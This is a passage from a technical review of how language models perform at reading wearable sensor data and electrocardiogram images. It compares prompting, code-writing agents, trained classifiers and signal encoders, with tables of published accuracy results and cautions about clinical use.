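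| Zheng and colleagues, full system | 7 | 80 | 76 |
| Ji and colleagues, stairs, direct answer | 2 | 57 | 14 |
| Ji and colleagues, wrist, direct answer | 4 | 47 | 29 |
| Ji and colleagues, stairs, step by step | 2 | 80 | 59 |
| Ji and colleagues, wrist, step by step | 4 | 79 | 72 |

Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scores in roughly the same range as Claude on UCI341 and the single model on original readings. HARGPT's optimistic conclusion therefore depends on the step-by-step prompt. Yoon and colleagues, however, found that asking GPT-4o for steps lowered its accuracy on readings given as digits. Testing a current model on the same set of windows, with and without time to reason, would help settle whether reasoning improves accuracy.

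**Similar activities.** HARGPT combined sitting and standing into one "sit-stand" class, which removed one of the hardest distinctions. If SensingAgents had done the same, its accuracy would have been about 7 points higher. Longer lists usually contain more pairs of similar activities, so a list of 18 is still harder than a list of four after correcting for guessing.

The inputs ranged from a step count to ten-minute averages, and each made different activities recognisable. Ten samples a second preserve the rhythm of walking, which a ten-minute average removes. Neither failure with averages nor success with a step count is therefore evidence of whether a model can read that rhythm.

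Public datasets may have been in a model's training data. *Large Language Models Memorize Sensor Datasets!* (Haresamudram, Rajasekhar and colleagues, 2024), cited by Konak, found evidence that a language model could reproduce parts of public wearable recordings. HARGPT, SensingAgents and ADL-LLM all used public data, while the Fitbit recordings came from the company's own users. Memorisation fits this pattern of scores, but the daily summaries are a simpler explanation for the failure on Fitbit data. Memorisation also can't explain why GPT-4 needed a written analysis to do well, unless the analysis helped it recall the data. Claude did badly on public datasets too, though it received them as features it is unlikely to have seen before.

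Language models beat trained models on data from new people in HARGPT and SensingAgents, where the trained models were weak or had learned from one person. The random forest learned from 8 to 50 people, depending on the dataset, and beat Claude by 56 points on all three. Trained models also led in the activity and fall tests by Yoon and colleagues and Daswani and colleagues. For anyone with labelled recordings from even eight people, a simple classifier is therefore worth training and testing on someone outside the training data before paying for a language model.

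## Reading electrocardiograms

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest to record the heart's electrical activity from twelve directions, called leads. A reader checks the rhythm and then measures parts of each beat. The PR interval runs from the start of the small wave before a beat to the start of the main spike, or QRS complex. The QT interval runs from there to the end of the T wave. The ST segment, between the spike and the T wave, often rises when a heart artery is blocked. Comparing leads gives the axis, the overall direction of the electrical activity.

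The differences that matter are small. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (2026) uses limits of 200 milliseconds for the PR interval and 120 for the width of the spike, and counts an ST segment as raised from 1 millimetre in most leads. On paper that moves at the common speed of 25 millimetres a second, a PR interval of 210 milliseconds is over the limit by a quarter of a millimetre. Some hospitals print at 50 millimetres a second, which doubles every width, so the reader also has to know the scale of the grid. The QT interval needs a correction for heart rate:

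corrected QT = QT / √(seconds between beats)

A QT interval of 400 milliseconds is normal at one beat per second. If beats are 0.64 seconds apart, dividing by the square root of that time gives a corrected QT of 400 / 0.8 = 500 milliseconds, well over the limit of 450. A raised ST segment is more significant if it appears in several leads that record from the same wall of the heart, and those leads may be far apart on the page. A plot used as a prompt therefore has to preserve fine detail, a scale and the positions of all twelve traces.

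### Thirty-six suspected heart attacks

Akar and colleagues used ECGs from 36 patients whose doctors had sent them for emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The angiography showed a blocked artery in 24 patients. The readers were Queen of Hearts (a network trained to detect blocked arteries), two general models, five emergency specialists and five residents (doctors still training in the specialty). The table gives one answer per recording, which is the majority answer from five runs for each general model and from five people for each group of doctors. Sensitivity is the share of blocked arteries found, and specificity is the share of the other recordings correctly judged to show no blocked artery.

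| Reader | Found (of 24) | False alarms (of 12) | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 24 | 12 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 | 96 | 67 | 86 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 | 54 | 92 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 | 58 | 50 | 56 |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 1 | 67 | 92 | 75 |
| Emergency residents | 15 | 6 | 63 | 50 | 58 |

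ChatGPT has the same accuracy as a program that always answers "yes", but it missed 11 blocked arteries and raised one false alarm, while all of that program's errors would be false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity, in percent, add up to 146 for ChatGPT and 108 for Gemini, compared with about 100 for guessing. ChatGPT therefore probably used some information in the recordings, while Gemini may have been guessing.

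Agreement between the five runs, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.49 for ChatGPT and 0.24 for Gemini. Agreement among the five specialists was 0.40, so Gemini's runs may agree with one another less than the specialists do, though the margins of error overlap. Queen of Hearts always gives the same output for the same image.

With so few recordings, most of these percentages are rough. ChatGPT's true sensitivity could be from 33 to 74 percent. Specificity was calculated from only 12 recordings, so each one changes it by about 8 percentage points, and the range for Queen of Hearts is 35 to 90 percent. The network's lead in sensitivity over every other reader is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead in accuracy over ChatGPT and the specialists could be.

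The wording of the question may also have favoured the network, Queen of Hearts. Akar and colleagues asked the doctors and general models whether the ECG showed a blocked artery "causing a STEMI", a heart attack with a raised ST segment. But the correct answer depended only on whether the artery was blocked, and by one estimate they cite, the usual limits for ST elevation identify only about 43 percent of blocked arteries. A reader who applied those limits strictly would miss many cases, whereas Queen of Hearts gave its usual output. The recordings have also been public since 2013, so any of the AI systems could have been trained on them.

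The number of false alarms also depends on the mix of patients. In another study that Akar and colleagues cite, 5.5 percent of 2,486 patients had a completely blocked artery, or 55 in every 1,000. At the rates in the table, Queen of Hearts would find 53 of those 55 and raise 315 false alarms, while ChatGPT would find 30 and raise 79. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the table's false-alarm rates come from 12 patients whose ECGs were worrying enough to send them for angiography, even though they had no blockage.

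### What the area under the curve adds

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, used a larger set of 928 ECG images from a heart institute in Pakistan. Of these, 239 came from people having a heart attack, and the rest came from healthy people, people with abnormal heartbeats and people who had previously had a heart attack. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the likelihood of a current heart attack on a five-step scale from "definitely not" to "definite", while ECG Buddy, a commercial network for reading ECG images, gave a numerical score.

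A rating becomes a yes-or-no answer only when someone chooses a cut-off. A low cut-off catches more heart attacks and raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the rate of false alarms for every possible cut-off gives a curve. The area under it is the AUROC used earlier for smartwatch activities, the chance that a true case gets a higher rating than another recording. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50 percent. These are the results, in percent:

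| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 0 | 100 | 74.2 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 76.2 | 65.95 | 57.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 6.2 | 29.6 | 51.6 |
| ECG Buddy | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 98.9 |

For both general models, the best cut-off counted only "definite" as a yes. Gemini chose "definite" for about 95 percent of images, including those of at least 241 of the 284 healthy people. Its sensitivity of 97 percent would look excellent on its own. With a single cut-off, the area under the curve is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For Gemini this is 51.7 percent, so its other four ratings added nothing. GPT-4o did slightly better than guessing, but its accuracy was still 8 points below that of always answering "no".

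Some of the researchers work for the maker of ECG Buddy, and all the images came from one institute, so the software's near-perfect score may not hold elsewhere. Still, neither problem easily explains a gap of more than 40 points.

Two clinicians also reviewed explanations from each model and judged 23 of GPT-4o's 40 completely incorrect and only 2 fully correct. For Gemini, 20 of 37 were completely incorrect and 12 fully correct. The sample deliberately included about as many wrong diagnoses as right ones, so these are not the rates a user would see. At least three of GPT-4o's completely incorrect explanations accompanied a correct diagnosis, because only 20 of its sampled diagnoses were wrong.

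### Waveforms or printed text

ECG machines often print measurements and a suggested diagnosis beside the traces, and a language model could repeat that text without using the waveform. Lee and colleagues ran their study partly because nobody knew whether earlier results came from such cues. They cropped the images to show only the traces, and the models scored low. They concluded that general models may rely mainly on text.

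The experiment's low scores without printed text can't show that the model depends on that text, because a model that reads ECGs badly with or without it would also score low. A proper test would give the model the same recordings with the printed text, without it, and with the text from another patient. Until someone runs that test, a good answer from a full printout is weak evidence that a model has read the traces.

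*Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models* also removed the printed text from 70 routine recordings made on a heart rhythm ward in Germany. Six general models each answered nine questions about every recording. The best, ChatGPT-5, got 493 of 630 answers right (78 percent), slightly fewer than the 497 it would have got by always giving the most common answer to each question. With rare and common answers weighted equally, it scored 61.8 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing on most of the questions. The other general models scored lower.

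The general models often missed basic findings. None found more than one of the nine cases of atrial fibrillation, or more than 3 of the 14 recordings with ST changes that suggested a poor blood supply to the heart. The best found 10 of 22 long QT intervals. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* reports that PULSE, a small language model trained on ECG images, was much better at recognising rhythms but scored only slightly better overall, at 64.4 percent.

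### Normal or abnormal

In *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*, Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026) asked three general models to decide whether ECGs were normal, a task that might seem easier than naming a disease. The researchers plotted each of 1,488 recordings from a Chinese hospital, about half of them normal, with and without the millimetre grid. If the grid helped the models measure, they should have scored higher with it.

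| Model | Area, no grid | Area, grid | Abnormal ECGs called abnormal, grid (%) | Normal ECGs called abnormal, grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 54 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 83 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.52 | 38 | 35 |

Guessing gives an area of 0.50. With the grid, GPT-5.2 answered "abnormal" more often and Gemini less often, but neither got clearly better at telling the two groups apart. Four networks trained on about 11,900 images from the same hospital reached areas of 0.92 to 0.94, and 0.85 to 0.86 on recordings from a separate collection.

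The images showed the traces at low resolution. Each image was at most 1,280 pixels wide and held two columns of ten-second traces, which at 25 millimetres a second need 500 millimetres of paper. One millimetre was therefore about 2.5 pixels at most, and a vision encoder might shrink that further. The trained networks' results show that images of this kind contain enough information, so the general models failed to use it. Close-ups of single leads might help them, but Ahammad and colleagues did not try that.

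They also gave no solved examples and asked only for a label and a confidence score, so they may underestimate what the models can do. Engelstein, Ramon-Gonen and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of the GPT-4o Model in Interpreting Electrocardiogram Images for Cardiac Diagnostics*, found that examples made a large difference. Given only the question, GPT-4o called almost every ECG abnormal and was right for 53 percent of 60 recordings, half of which were normal. Written guidance raised this to 63 percent. With guidance and ten labelled examples, accuracy reached 83 percent on the remaining 50 recordings, with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 97 percent.

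This is the best result here for a general model, and it was consistent across five runs. But the published margin of about 1.5 points reflects only variation between runs. With 50 recordings, the sampling error alone is about 10 points either way. Engelstein and colleagues also chose clear recordings with a single diagnosis each, which are easier than the usual mix. Even on these, GPT-4o missed three in ten abnormal ECGs. Its best score at choosing among six diagnoses was 41 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

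### The weakest task in a heart clinic

More recent models also read ECGs poorly. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models released between February and May 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 13 tasks based on records from a Shanghai hospital. ECG reading had the lowest average score, 17.25 out of 100, and the best model scored only 20.15. The same models averaged 86 when combining written test reports into a summary.

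These scores combine the share of expected findings that an answer mentioned with a rating of its overall quality, so they are not percentages of correct diagnoses. Random guessing gives no meaningful baseline on such a task, and the comparison included no trained ECG network. On several other tasks, the quality rating was about 50 points higher than the share of findings, because fluent answers left out important details. On ECGs the two were within 2 points, so the answers were poor by both measures.

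Part of the low average may come from strict reference answers. On the benchmark's five-option ethics questions, the models averaged 17.34 percent, below the 20 percent expected from guessing, and Li and colleagues accept that faulty answer keys could be the reason. The ECG task used separate reference answers that senior cardiologists had reviewed, but human readers would have to be tested on the same task to show how high a competent reader scores.

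The newest models in that test came out in May 2026, and there seems to be no diagnostic test of general models released since then. Later models may read ECGs better, but their scores in mathematics or programming aren't enough to assume so, since CardioBench shows how much one model's ability can vary between tasks.

### Training on measured features

In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a language model to base its reading on measurements. A conventional program first measured heart rate, intervals and wave heights in each lead. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 then turned the measurements into a written interpretation, following limits and steps from an ECG textbook. The researchers trained ECG-R1, which takes in both the signal and its image, on 30,000 of these interpretations and an existing set of ECG questions and answers. A second round of training rewarded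 it for naming the right evidence as well as the right diagnosis.

The test had 2,381 recordings. DeepSeek graded the answers, and another language model, GLM-5, graded them again as a check. In the table, "diagnoses" is the percentage of diagnostic claims that were at least partly right, and "features" is a score out of 100 for referring to actual features of the ECG.

| Model | Type | Diagnoses, DeepSeek | Diagnoses, GLM-5 | Features, DeepSeek | Features, GLM-5 |
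|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 13 | 14 | 30 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | General | 31 | 32 | 47 | 55 |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 25 | 29 | 42 | 48 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Medical | 29 | 34 | 33 | 45 |
| PULSE | ECG | 66 | 71 | 42 | 49 |
| GEM | ECG | 75 | 79 | 65 | 74 |
| ECG-R1 | ECG | 80 | 83 | 81 | 87 |

Training on ECGs helped, but general medical training hardly did. ECG-R1 is built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general model that got only 20 percent of its diagnoses right when graded by DeepSeek. The poor results of general models therefore do not reflect a fixed limit of language models.

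Jin and colleagues describe severe invented findings as widespread in general and medical models. Answers often had the structure and vocabulary of a proper ECG report but cited wrong evidence. The feature score doesn't count inventions, because vague answers also score low. Four cardiologists provided more direct evidence by rating answers for 100 recordings. On a five-point scale for freedom from medical errors, where 3 means "some errors", GPT-5.1 averaged 2.8 and ECG-R1 4.3. ECG_ReasonEval comes closer still to counting inventions, because it uses code to check each claimed finding against the recording.

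The training data for both ECG-R1 and GEM, an earlier ECG model, used measured features, so the measurements alone don't explain ECG-R1's lead. To isolate the effect of the textbook steps, Jin and colleagues trained the same model on each kind of interpretation, using identical recordings. The textbook version raised diagnostic accuracy from 74 to 79 percent and the feature score from 66 to 80. Those gains came from adding clear limits for interpreting the measurements. The rewards for evidence added less than one point to diagnostic accuracy.

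DeepSeek both wrote the training interpretations and graded the results, so its grades may have favoured ECG-R1's style. When GLM-5 did the grading, ECG-R1 still ranked first for diagnoses and features, but GEM scored slightly higher for citing valid evidence from particular leads. ECG-R1 beat GEM on two of five standard classification tests, did worse on two and did about the same on one. Its reasoning is less reliable than its diagnoses, since Oh and colleagues found that it completed fewer than two of four reasoning steps per finding. Jin and colleagues add that it still struggles with QT intervals and that its second round of training concentrated on common kinds of report.

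### What a safe use could look like

It would be sensible for a validated ECG program to make the measurements and suggest a diagnosis, and for a clinician to check both against the traces. A language model could then explain the confirmed result or summarise it with the rest of the patient's record. Its input would be the kind of written material that it handled well in CardioBench. ECG programs can be validated on a large scale. *Artificial intelligence based automated interpretation of images* describes ECG-GPT, which writes interpretations from ECG images. Its developers trained it on 2.9 million recordings and tested it on 4.1 million from seven health settings, including hospitals in the United States and sources in Brazil, Britain and Germany.

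Akar and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's low rate of false alarms could make it useful as a second reader, to prevent unnecessary emergency procedures. Their own data show that this could be dangerous. The overlap between two readers can be worked out from the published significance tests, which depend on the recordings where they disagreed. Of the 24 blocked arteries, 12 were detected by both Queen of Hearts and ChatGPT. Requiring both to say "yes" would therefore have missed half the blocked arteries, though it would have removed all the false alarms. Acting when either said "yes" would have caught all 24, one more than Queen of Hearts alone, with 5 false alarms instead of 4.

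A general model's reading of an ECG as normal is no reason for someone at home to delay getting help for chest pain. A reading that shows a heart attack isn't reliable either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled many healthy people as definitely having one. These tests all used twelve-lead recordings, so they don't support claims about the single-lead ECGs that watches record. Beating specialists on isolated images also doesn't show that a program improves treatment, because doctors in practice also know the patient's symptoms, blood tests and earlier ECGs.

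A hospital that wants to try a newer model should test it on recordings from its own patients, with the printed text removed and the diagnoses confirmed by other means. The number of true cases matters more than the total number of recordings. If a model misses none of 60 heart attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 heart attacks without a miss.

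## Letting code or a trained encoder do the measuring

Several of the better results on watch data and heart recordings came from systems that did not rely on a prompted model to measure the signal. SensingAgents called ready-made programs, while SensorLM and ECG-R1 were trained on large collections of recordings. A general model can likewise write or call code, or receive the signal through a trained encoder. Both approaches can raise accuracy, but they can also limit the system to the sensors and questions its developers had in mind.

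### One question, step by step

Suppose someone asks whether a watch wearer (A) walked throughout a ten-second window, (B) walked and then stopped, or (C) stayed still. In the coding setup of Rechtorík and colleagues, the prompt would contain the question, the name of each series and a list of Python libraries. The table for each series has a single unnamed column, so the question must also give the sampling rate.

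The model might begin with this program, which splits the x axis into frequencies and prints the strongest one:

```
import numpy as np
def main(tables):
    x = tables["x_axis"].iloc[:, 0].to_numpy()
    strength = np.abs(np.fft.rfft(x - x.mean()))
    frequency = np.fft.rfftfreq(len(x), d=1/100)
    print(frequency[strength.argmax()])
```

The computer runs the program and returns 1.9. The model interprets this as 1.9 swings a second, a normal rhythm for walking. If it answered now, it would probably choose A. The number is correct, but someone who walked for seven seconds and then stood still would produce about the same number. Another program could calculate the standard deviation for each second. If the output is about 0.2 g for the first seven seconds and 0.01 g for the last three, the answer is B.

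The model reads two short outputs instead of 1,000 values, and anyone can check those outputs by rerunning the programs. The setup isn't specific to watches, so it could work for any sensor whose readings fit in a table, as long as the model can identify what to measure.

### What code added

Rechtorík and colleagues tested two open models on the 746 questions of TimeSeriesExam. They also tested one of the models on 2,000 questions adapted from the benchmark by Fons and colleagues. These are the accuracies in percent:

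| Test and model | Guessing | Numbers | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesExam, gpt-oss-120b | 40.1 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 78.0 |
| TimeSeriesExam, qwen3-next-80b | 40.1 | 63.5 | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| Adapted questions, gpt-oss-120b | 29.3 | 55.6 | 63.0 | 65.6 |

Models scored best every time when they had both the digits and code. Code alone beat digits alone for gpt-oss-120b, although the 5-point lead on TimeSeriesExam is less certain than the 7-point lead on the larger test. For qwen3-next-80b, code alone scored 7 points lower than digits alone, which Rechtorík and colleagues attribute to weak programming. How well the approach works for other models therefore depends on how well they write code.

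Some of gpt-oss-120b's gain from code may come from reaching the token limit less often. On TimeSeriesExam, it used 3.3 times as many tokens with digits as with code. It reached the 30,000-token limit and had to answer at once in 26.8 percent of its digits-only answers, compared with 4.2 percent with code. A higher limit might not have helped, since 30,000 did best in a preliminary trial of limits up to 40,000.

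Code helped most with questions that call for a statistical test. On the adapted questions, accuracy at judging whether a series is stationary (keeps the same average and spread over time) rose from 28 to 46 percent. Prompting with digits alone was more accurate for abrupt changes (52 percent against 44) and outliers (74 against 65), both of which a reader can often spot by looking down a list. That may be why combining digits and code works so well, since the model can look at the values before deciding what to calculate.

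### Correct numbers, wrong conclusions

To find out why answers were wrong, Rechtorík and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b check all the models' answers, including its own, for a list of problems. The table gives the percentage of answers with each problem, over both models and both tests:

| Problem | Numbers | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable kind of analysis | 33 | 10 | 9 |
| Suitable kind of analysis, wrong method | 7 | 24 | 19 |
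| Misread its own results | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| Programming mistake that affected the result | – | 4 | 3 |
| *Wrong answers* | *41* | *37* | *31* |

The models often had no workable plan without code. When they could use code, they usually chose a suitable kind of analysis but a poor version of it, such as a test with an arbitrary threshold, and trusted the output. In 95 percent of the answers where the coding agents used a wrong method, they also misread the results.

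In one example, the agent was asked how the period of a square wave changed over 1,024 values. Its program looked for sign changes and found none after position 510, so the agent concluded that the wave had stopped there and missed a change in the pattern. The program's output was correct, but it didn't support that conclusion, because a wave that drifts above zero can continue without changing sign.

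Models often misread their own results when they use code, but the rate was higher without code. The label "misread its own results" may often mean little more than "got the question wrong", because its rate is close to the share of wrong answers in every column and the checking model saw the correct answer before it judged. The checker agreed with human labels 90 percent of the time, but on only 36 examples, and the two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.57). The shift from unsuitable analyses to wrong methods is more informative, because those two problems moved in opposite directions.

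### Measuring first, answering afterwards

*LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 47 papers, describes a common design in which a language model plans the analysis and separate tools do the calculations. *Zero-Shot Time-Series Question Answering via Decoupled Perception and Reasoning* (Xie, Yuan and Wang, 2026) builds on this idea with TSHarness, which separates measuring from answering.

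A language model reads the question and at most 48 values of each series, then picks tools from a fixed library. The tools detect trends, cycles, sudden changes, outliers and delays between series. They run on the full series, and ordinary software copies their results into a structured record, so the model can't miscopy a number. The same model then answers using the record and a provisional answer it gave earlier from the raw values. It may request one more round of measurements.

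In one question, the model had to decide whether a series of 128 values contained a spike, a level shift or no obvious outlier. The tools found a drop of 2.48 between two neighbouring values and a lasting change in level at the same place. They also reported a strong downward trend, as a straight line fitted to a downward step would show. The model combined the drop with the lower level afterwards and correctly chose the level shift.

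Xie and colleagues developed the tools, along with stored advice on how to use them, on TSRBench. They then froze the system and tested it on five other benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in percent for two models answering directly and with TSHarness:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B, direct | Qwen3.8-27B, TSHarness | GPT-5.6-sol, direct | GPT-5.6-sol, TSHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSRBench (used for development) | 43.7 | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
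| Time-MQA | 58.0 | 65.8 | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| ChatTime | 74.1 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 96.9 |
| CaTS-Bench | 93.0 | 96.6 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| TSAQA | 52.2 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| TimeOmni-1 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 75.7 | 74.8 |

Random guessing would score about 29 percent on TSRBench. Most questions in the other benchmarks are multiple-choice or true-or-false, and guessing would typically get 25 to 50 percent of those right. With about 400 questions per benchmark, changes of a few points could be due to chance.

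The average gain on the five new benchmarks was 9 points for Qwen and under 3 for GPT-5.6-sol. About half of Qwen's gain came from ChatTime, whose questions cover trends, volatility, cycles and outliers in artificial series. These are almost exactly the properties the tools measure. The tools were also less necessary for GPT-5.6-sol. When it answered directly, it scored about 11 points higher on its TSRBench questions than GPT-5 had scored from numbers on the full test.

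The gain came from the measurements. Without the tools, Qwen's average on the new benchmarks fell from 74.6 to 63.1 percent, below the 65.7 percent it got by answering directly. Removing the stored advice made no difference on these benchmarks. Measurements can also mislead a model. On TSAQA, GPT-5.6-sol's final answers were 2.7 points less accurate than its provisional ones.

A fixed library makes TSHarness less flexible than a model that writes its own programs. Reading the PR interval of an ECG, for example, would require a tool that finds the start of each wave. But people can test a small set of tools thoroughly, which is impossible when a model writes a new program for every question.

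### When the calculation is the easy part

*TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents that could run code, search for documents and keep notes. Its 60 tasks repeat with each new release of official statistics, such as the data used to monitor El Niño, which are quite different from sensor recordings. For each release, the agent answers set questions and writes a report without seeing the official account. The score averages the accuracy of the answers with ratings of the report's coverage, faithfulness and quality, so there is no simple chance-level score to compare it with.

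All six models scored above 92 out of 100 on easy tasks, which mostly ask about the current state of the series. On hard tasks, the best scored 72.7 and the worst 53.1. Much of the drop comes from the kinds of question asked. GPT-5.4 scored 96 on detecting changes, but no model scored above 47 on explaining them or above 43 on forecasting. Hard tasks also require evidence from documents, so code alone is not enough to solve them.

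Some agents also read the wrong rows or dates, or calculated over the wrong period. With watch data, the equivalent mistake would be measuring the wrong seconds of a recording. A program can guard against this by printing the start and end of the period it used.

### How patches of signal become vectors

An encoder learns from its training data what to keep from a signal, so nobody has to choose the measurements in advance. *TimeSense* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for a model that follows ChatTS, an earlier language model with a signal encoder.

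The software cuts each channel into short, non-overlapping stretches called patches. If each patch holds 20 values, one axis of the ten-second watch window gives 50 patches. TimeSense also attaches each value's position in the series, so a patch becomes 40 numbers. A small network turns these into one vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors, often several thousand entries. The software then inserts the patch vectors among the words of the question, with a marker before and after them. The window's three axes take 150 vectors in total, compared with about 15,000 tokens when written as digits.

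ChatTS was trained mainly on artificial series. A program chose properties such as a trend or a spike, generated a series with them, and used them to write questions and answers. OpenTSLM was trained on medical signals paired with text. Its developers tried two designs, one that places the encoder's vectors among the words and another that keeps them separate and adds layers to the language model that take them as input.

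Compression costs precision. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeOmni-o1*, use a model trained for forecasting as the encoder and squeeze its output into a limited number of vectors. The longer the recording, the longer the stretch each vector has to cover. TimeOmni-o1 beat six other models for time series in 11 of 12 fields. But the language model inside it, trained on the same data and given the series as digits, did better in two fields where questions ask for exact values from short series. (The scoring differs between fields, so no single guessing score applies.)

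### Two pictures of the same signal

In October 2026, Zisling and colleagues gave a model both a line plot of each signal and a delay embedding, an image that shows how short stretches of the signal resemble one another. To make this image, a program slides a window along the series in small steps and places the overlapping stretches side by side as columns, with brightness showing the value. A steady rhythm appears as parallel diagonal stripes and a single event as one streak.

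The program rescales the whole delay image so that its values run from 0 to 1. A series *x* therefore produces the same image as *ax* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. A gentle movement and a vigorous one with the same shape look identical in the delay image, so the model has to get the size from the line plot. The two views have separate vision encoders, which supply 230 vectors for the plot and 64 for the delay image.

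The researchers built the model on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained versions with different views in the same way. Their scores on TSRBench, where guessing gets about 29 percent, were:

| Views | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B with plots, before this training | 38.9 |
| Delay image only | 40.5 |
| Line plot only | 45.2 |
| Delay image through both encoders | 42.6 |
| Line plot through both encoders | 44.8 |
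| Line plot and delay image | 53.2 |

Feeding the same picture to both encoders did not help, so the 8-point gain over the plot alone came from combining views rather than from a larger network. The perception score was slightly lower with two views (86.4 percent) than with one (87.4 percent).

Most of the gain came from event prediction, where accuracy rose from 21.7 to 84.2 percent. The published percentages imply that this task has about 360 of the 4,125 questions, so it accounts for roughly 5.5 of the 8 points. The plot-only version scored far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, probably because it kept choosing the rarer answer, as some general models do on this task. If it had always chosen the more common answer, the two-view model's overall lead would have been about 3 points instead of 8, which could still be a real improvement.

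To train the model, Zisling and colleagues generated 100,000 reasoning questions with the same tasks and formats as TSRBench, though none came from the benchmark itself. This doesn't affect the comparison between versions, which had the same training, but it makes the 53.2 percent score weak evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar questions.

### Outside the training data

Models trained on signals often do worse than general models when the questions change. On TSRBench, ChatTS scored 33.5 percent, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38.9 percent from plots without special training. In tests by Xie and colleagues, ChatTime, which represents numerical values with their own symbols instead of using an encoder, scored 89 percent on its own benchmark but between 10 and 29 percent on five others. Some of those scores are below chance, partly because unusable answers counted as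 wrong. ChatTime is also built on a language model from 2023.

TimeSeriesExam allows a wider comparison. Most of these scores come from Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*, who tested several models themselves and collected published results for others:

| Model | How it received the series | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 40.1 |
| OpenTSLM, 1 billion parameters | Encoder | 26.8 |
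| ChatTS, 14 billion | Encoder | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Series and summary statistics in the prompt | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | Plot | 75.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Digits and code | 78.0 |
| TeeMoE, built on Qwen3.6-27B | Series and summary statistics in the prompt | 78.6 |
| Two-view model | Plot and delay image | 89.9 |

The encoder models are smaller than the general ones, and OpenTSLM was trained on medical tasks, so the table can't separate the effect of the encoder from the effects of size and training. A simpler explanation for the two-view model's high score is that its training included 20,640 questions from a modified version of the program that generated the exam.

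Some of OpenTSLM's developers also worked on TeeMoE, which answers these questions without a signal encoder. Special training added less than 4 points to the score Qwen3.6-27B already got from the series and its statistics. On TSRBench, similar statistics added about a point or less to the scores of models that already had the digits and a plot.

Training can also teach a model to overlook the signal. A typical encoder model learns only from the words of the correct answer, and many of those words are predictable from the question. In *TimeSense*, Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary words contributed far more to the training error than the numbers that described the series. When the model wrote about the series, its attention also went mostly to the instructions. Their remedy makes the model rebuild the original signal from its internal vectors while it learns to answer:

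total error = error in the answer's words + error in the rebuilt signal

The second term compares the values and frequencies of the two signals. Removing parts of this remedy lowered scores by up to 15 percent on a task that involved dividing a series into trends. However, the training and test series came from the same generator, and neither attention nor training error shows directly whether an answer depends on the signal. Swapping signals between questions would test that, and is worth doing before relying on any encoder model.

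### Choosing an approach

No study seems to compare prompting, code, a trained encoder and an ordinary classifier on the same recordings, so anyone choosing between them has to rely on results from separate studies. The best starting point depends mostly on how fixed the question is and how much data is available.

| Situation | Start with | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| A few questions about the shape of a short recording, where mistakes cost little | A plot prompt | Signals with known answers, drawn in the same way |
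| A question about a rate, duration, size or delay, or a recording too long for a prompt | Code, with the digits or a plot if they fit | The program's output on a recording measured by hand |
| A fixed list of labels, with labelled recordings from several people or machines | An ordinary classifier | People or machines left out of the training data |
| Many kinds of question about one type of sensor, with a large collection of recordings and matching text | A trained encoder | A new device, new kinds of question and swapped signals |

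**An ordinary classifier** is enough when the output is one of a few fixed labels. Konak's random forest far outscored Claude at recognising activities. A classifier also costs almost nothing to run continuously. If users want an explanation in words, a language model can write one from the classifier's label and the measured features, and software can check the measurements in the explanation. Adding a new activity requires retraining the classifier.

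**Code** suits questions that need a measurement, particularly when the user can't predict the next question. The model should see the signal as well as have access to the program, given how much the combination helped gpt-oss-120b. It should also state what result would count against its answer before it runs the program, which makes it easier to spot if it interprets the output to suit that answer.

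For continuous monitoring, having the model write a program once is usually better than calling a model for every window, as SensingAgents does. The program can be tested on labelled recordings and then run without the model. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes ARGOS, a system that works similarly. It creates fixed rules to correct an existing anomaly detector's mistakes, then combines the rules' output with the detector's.

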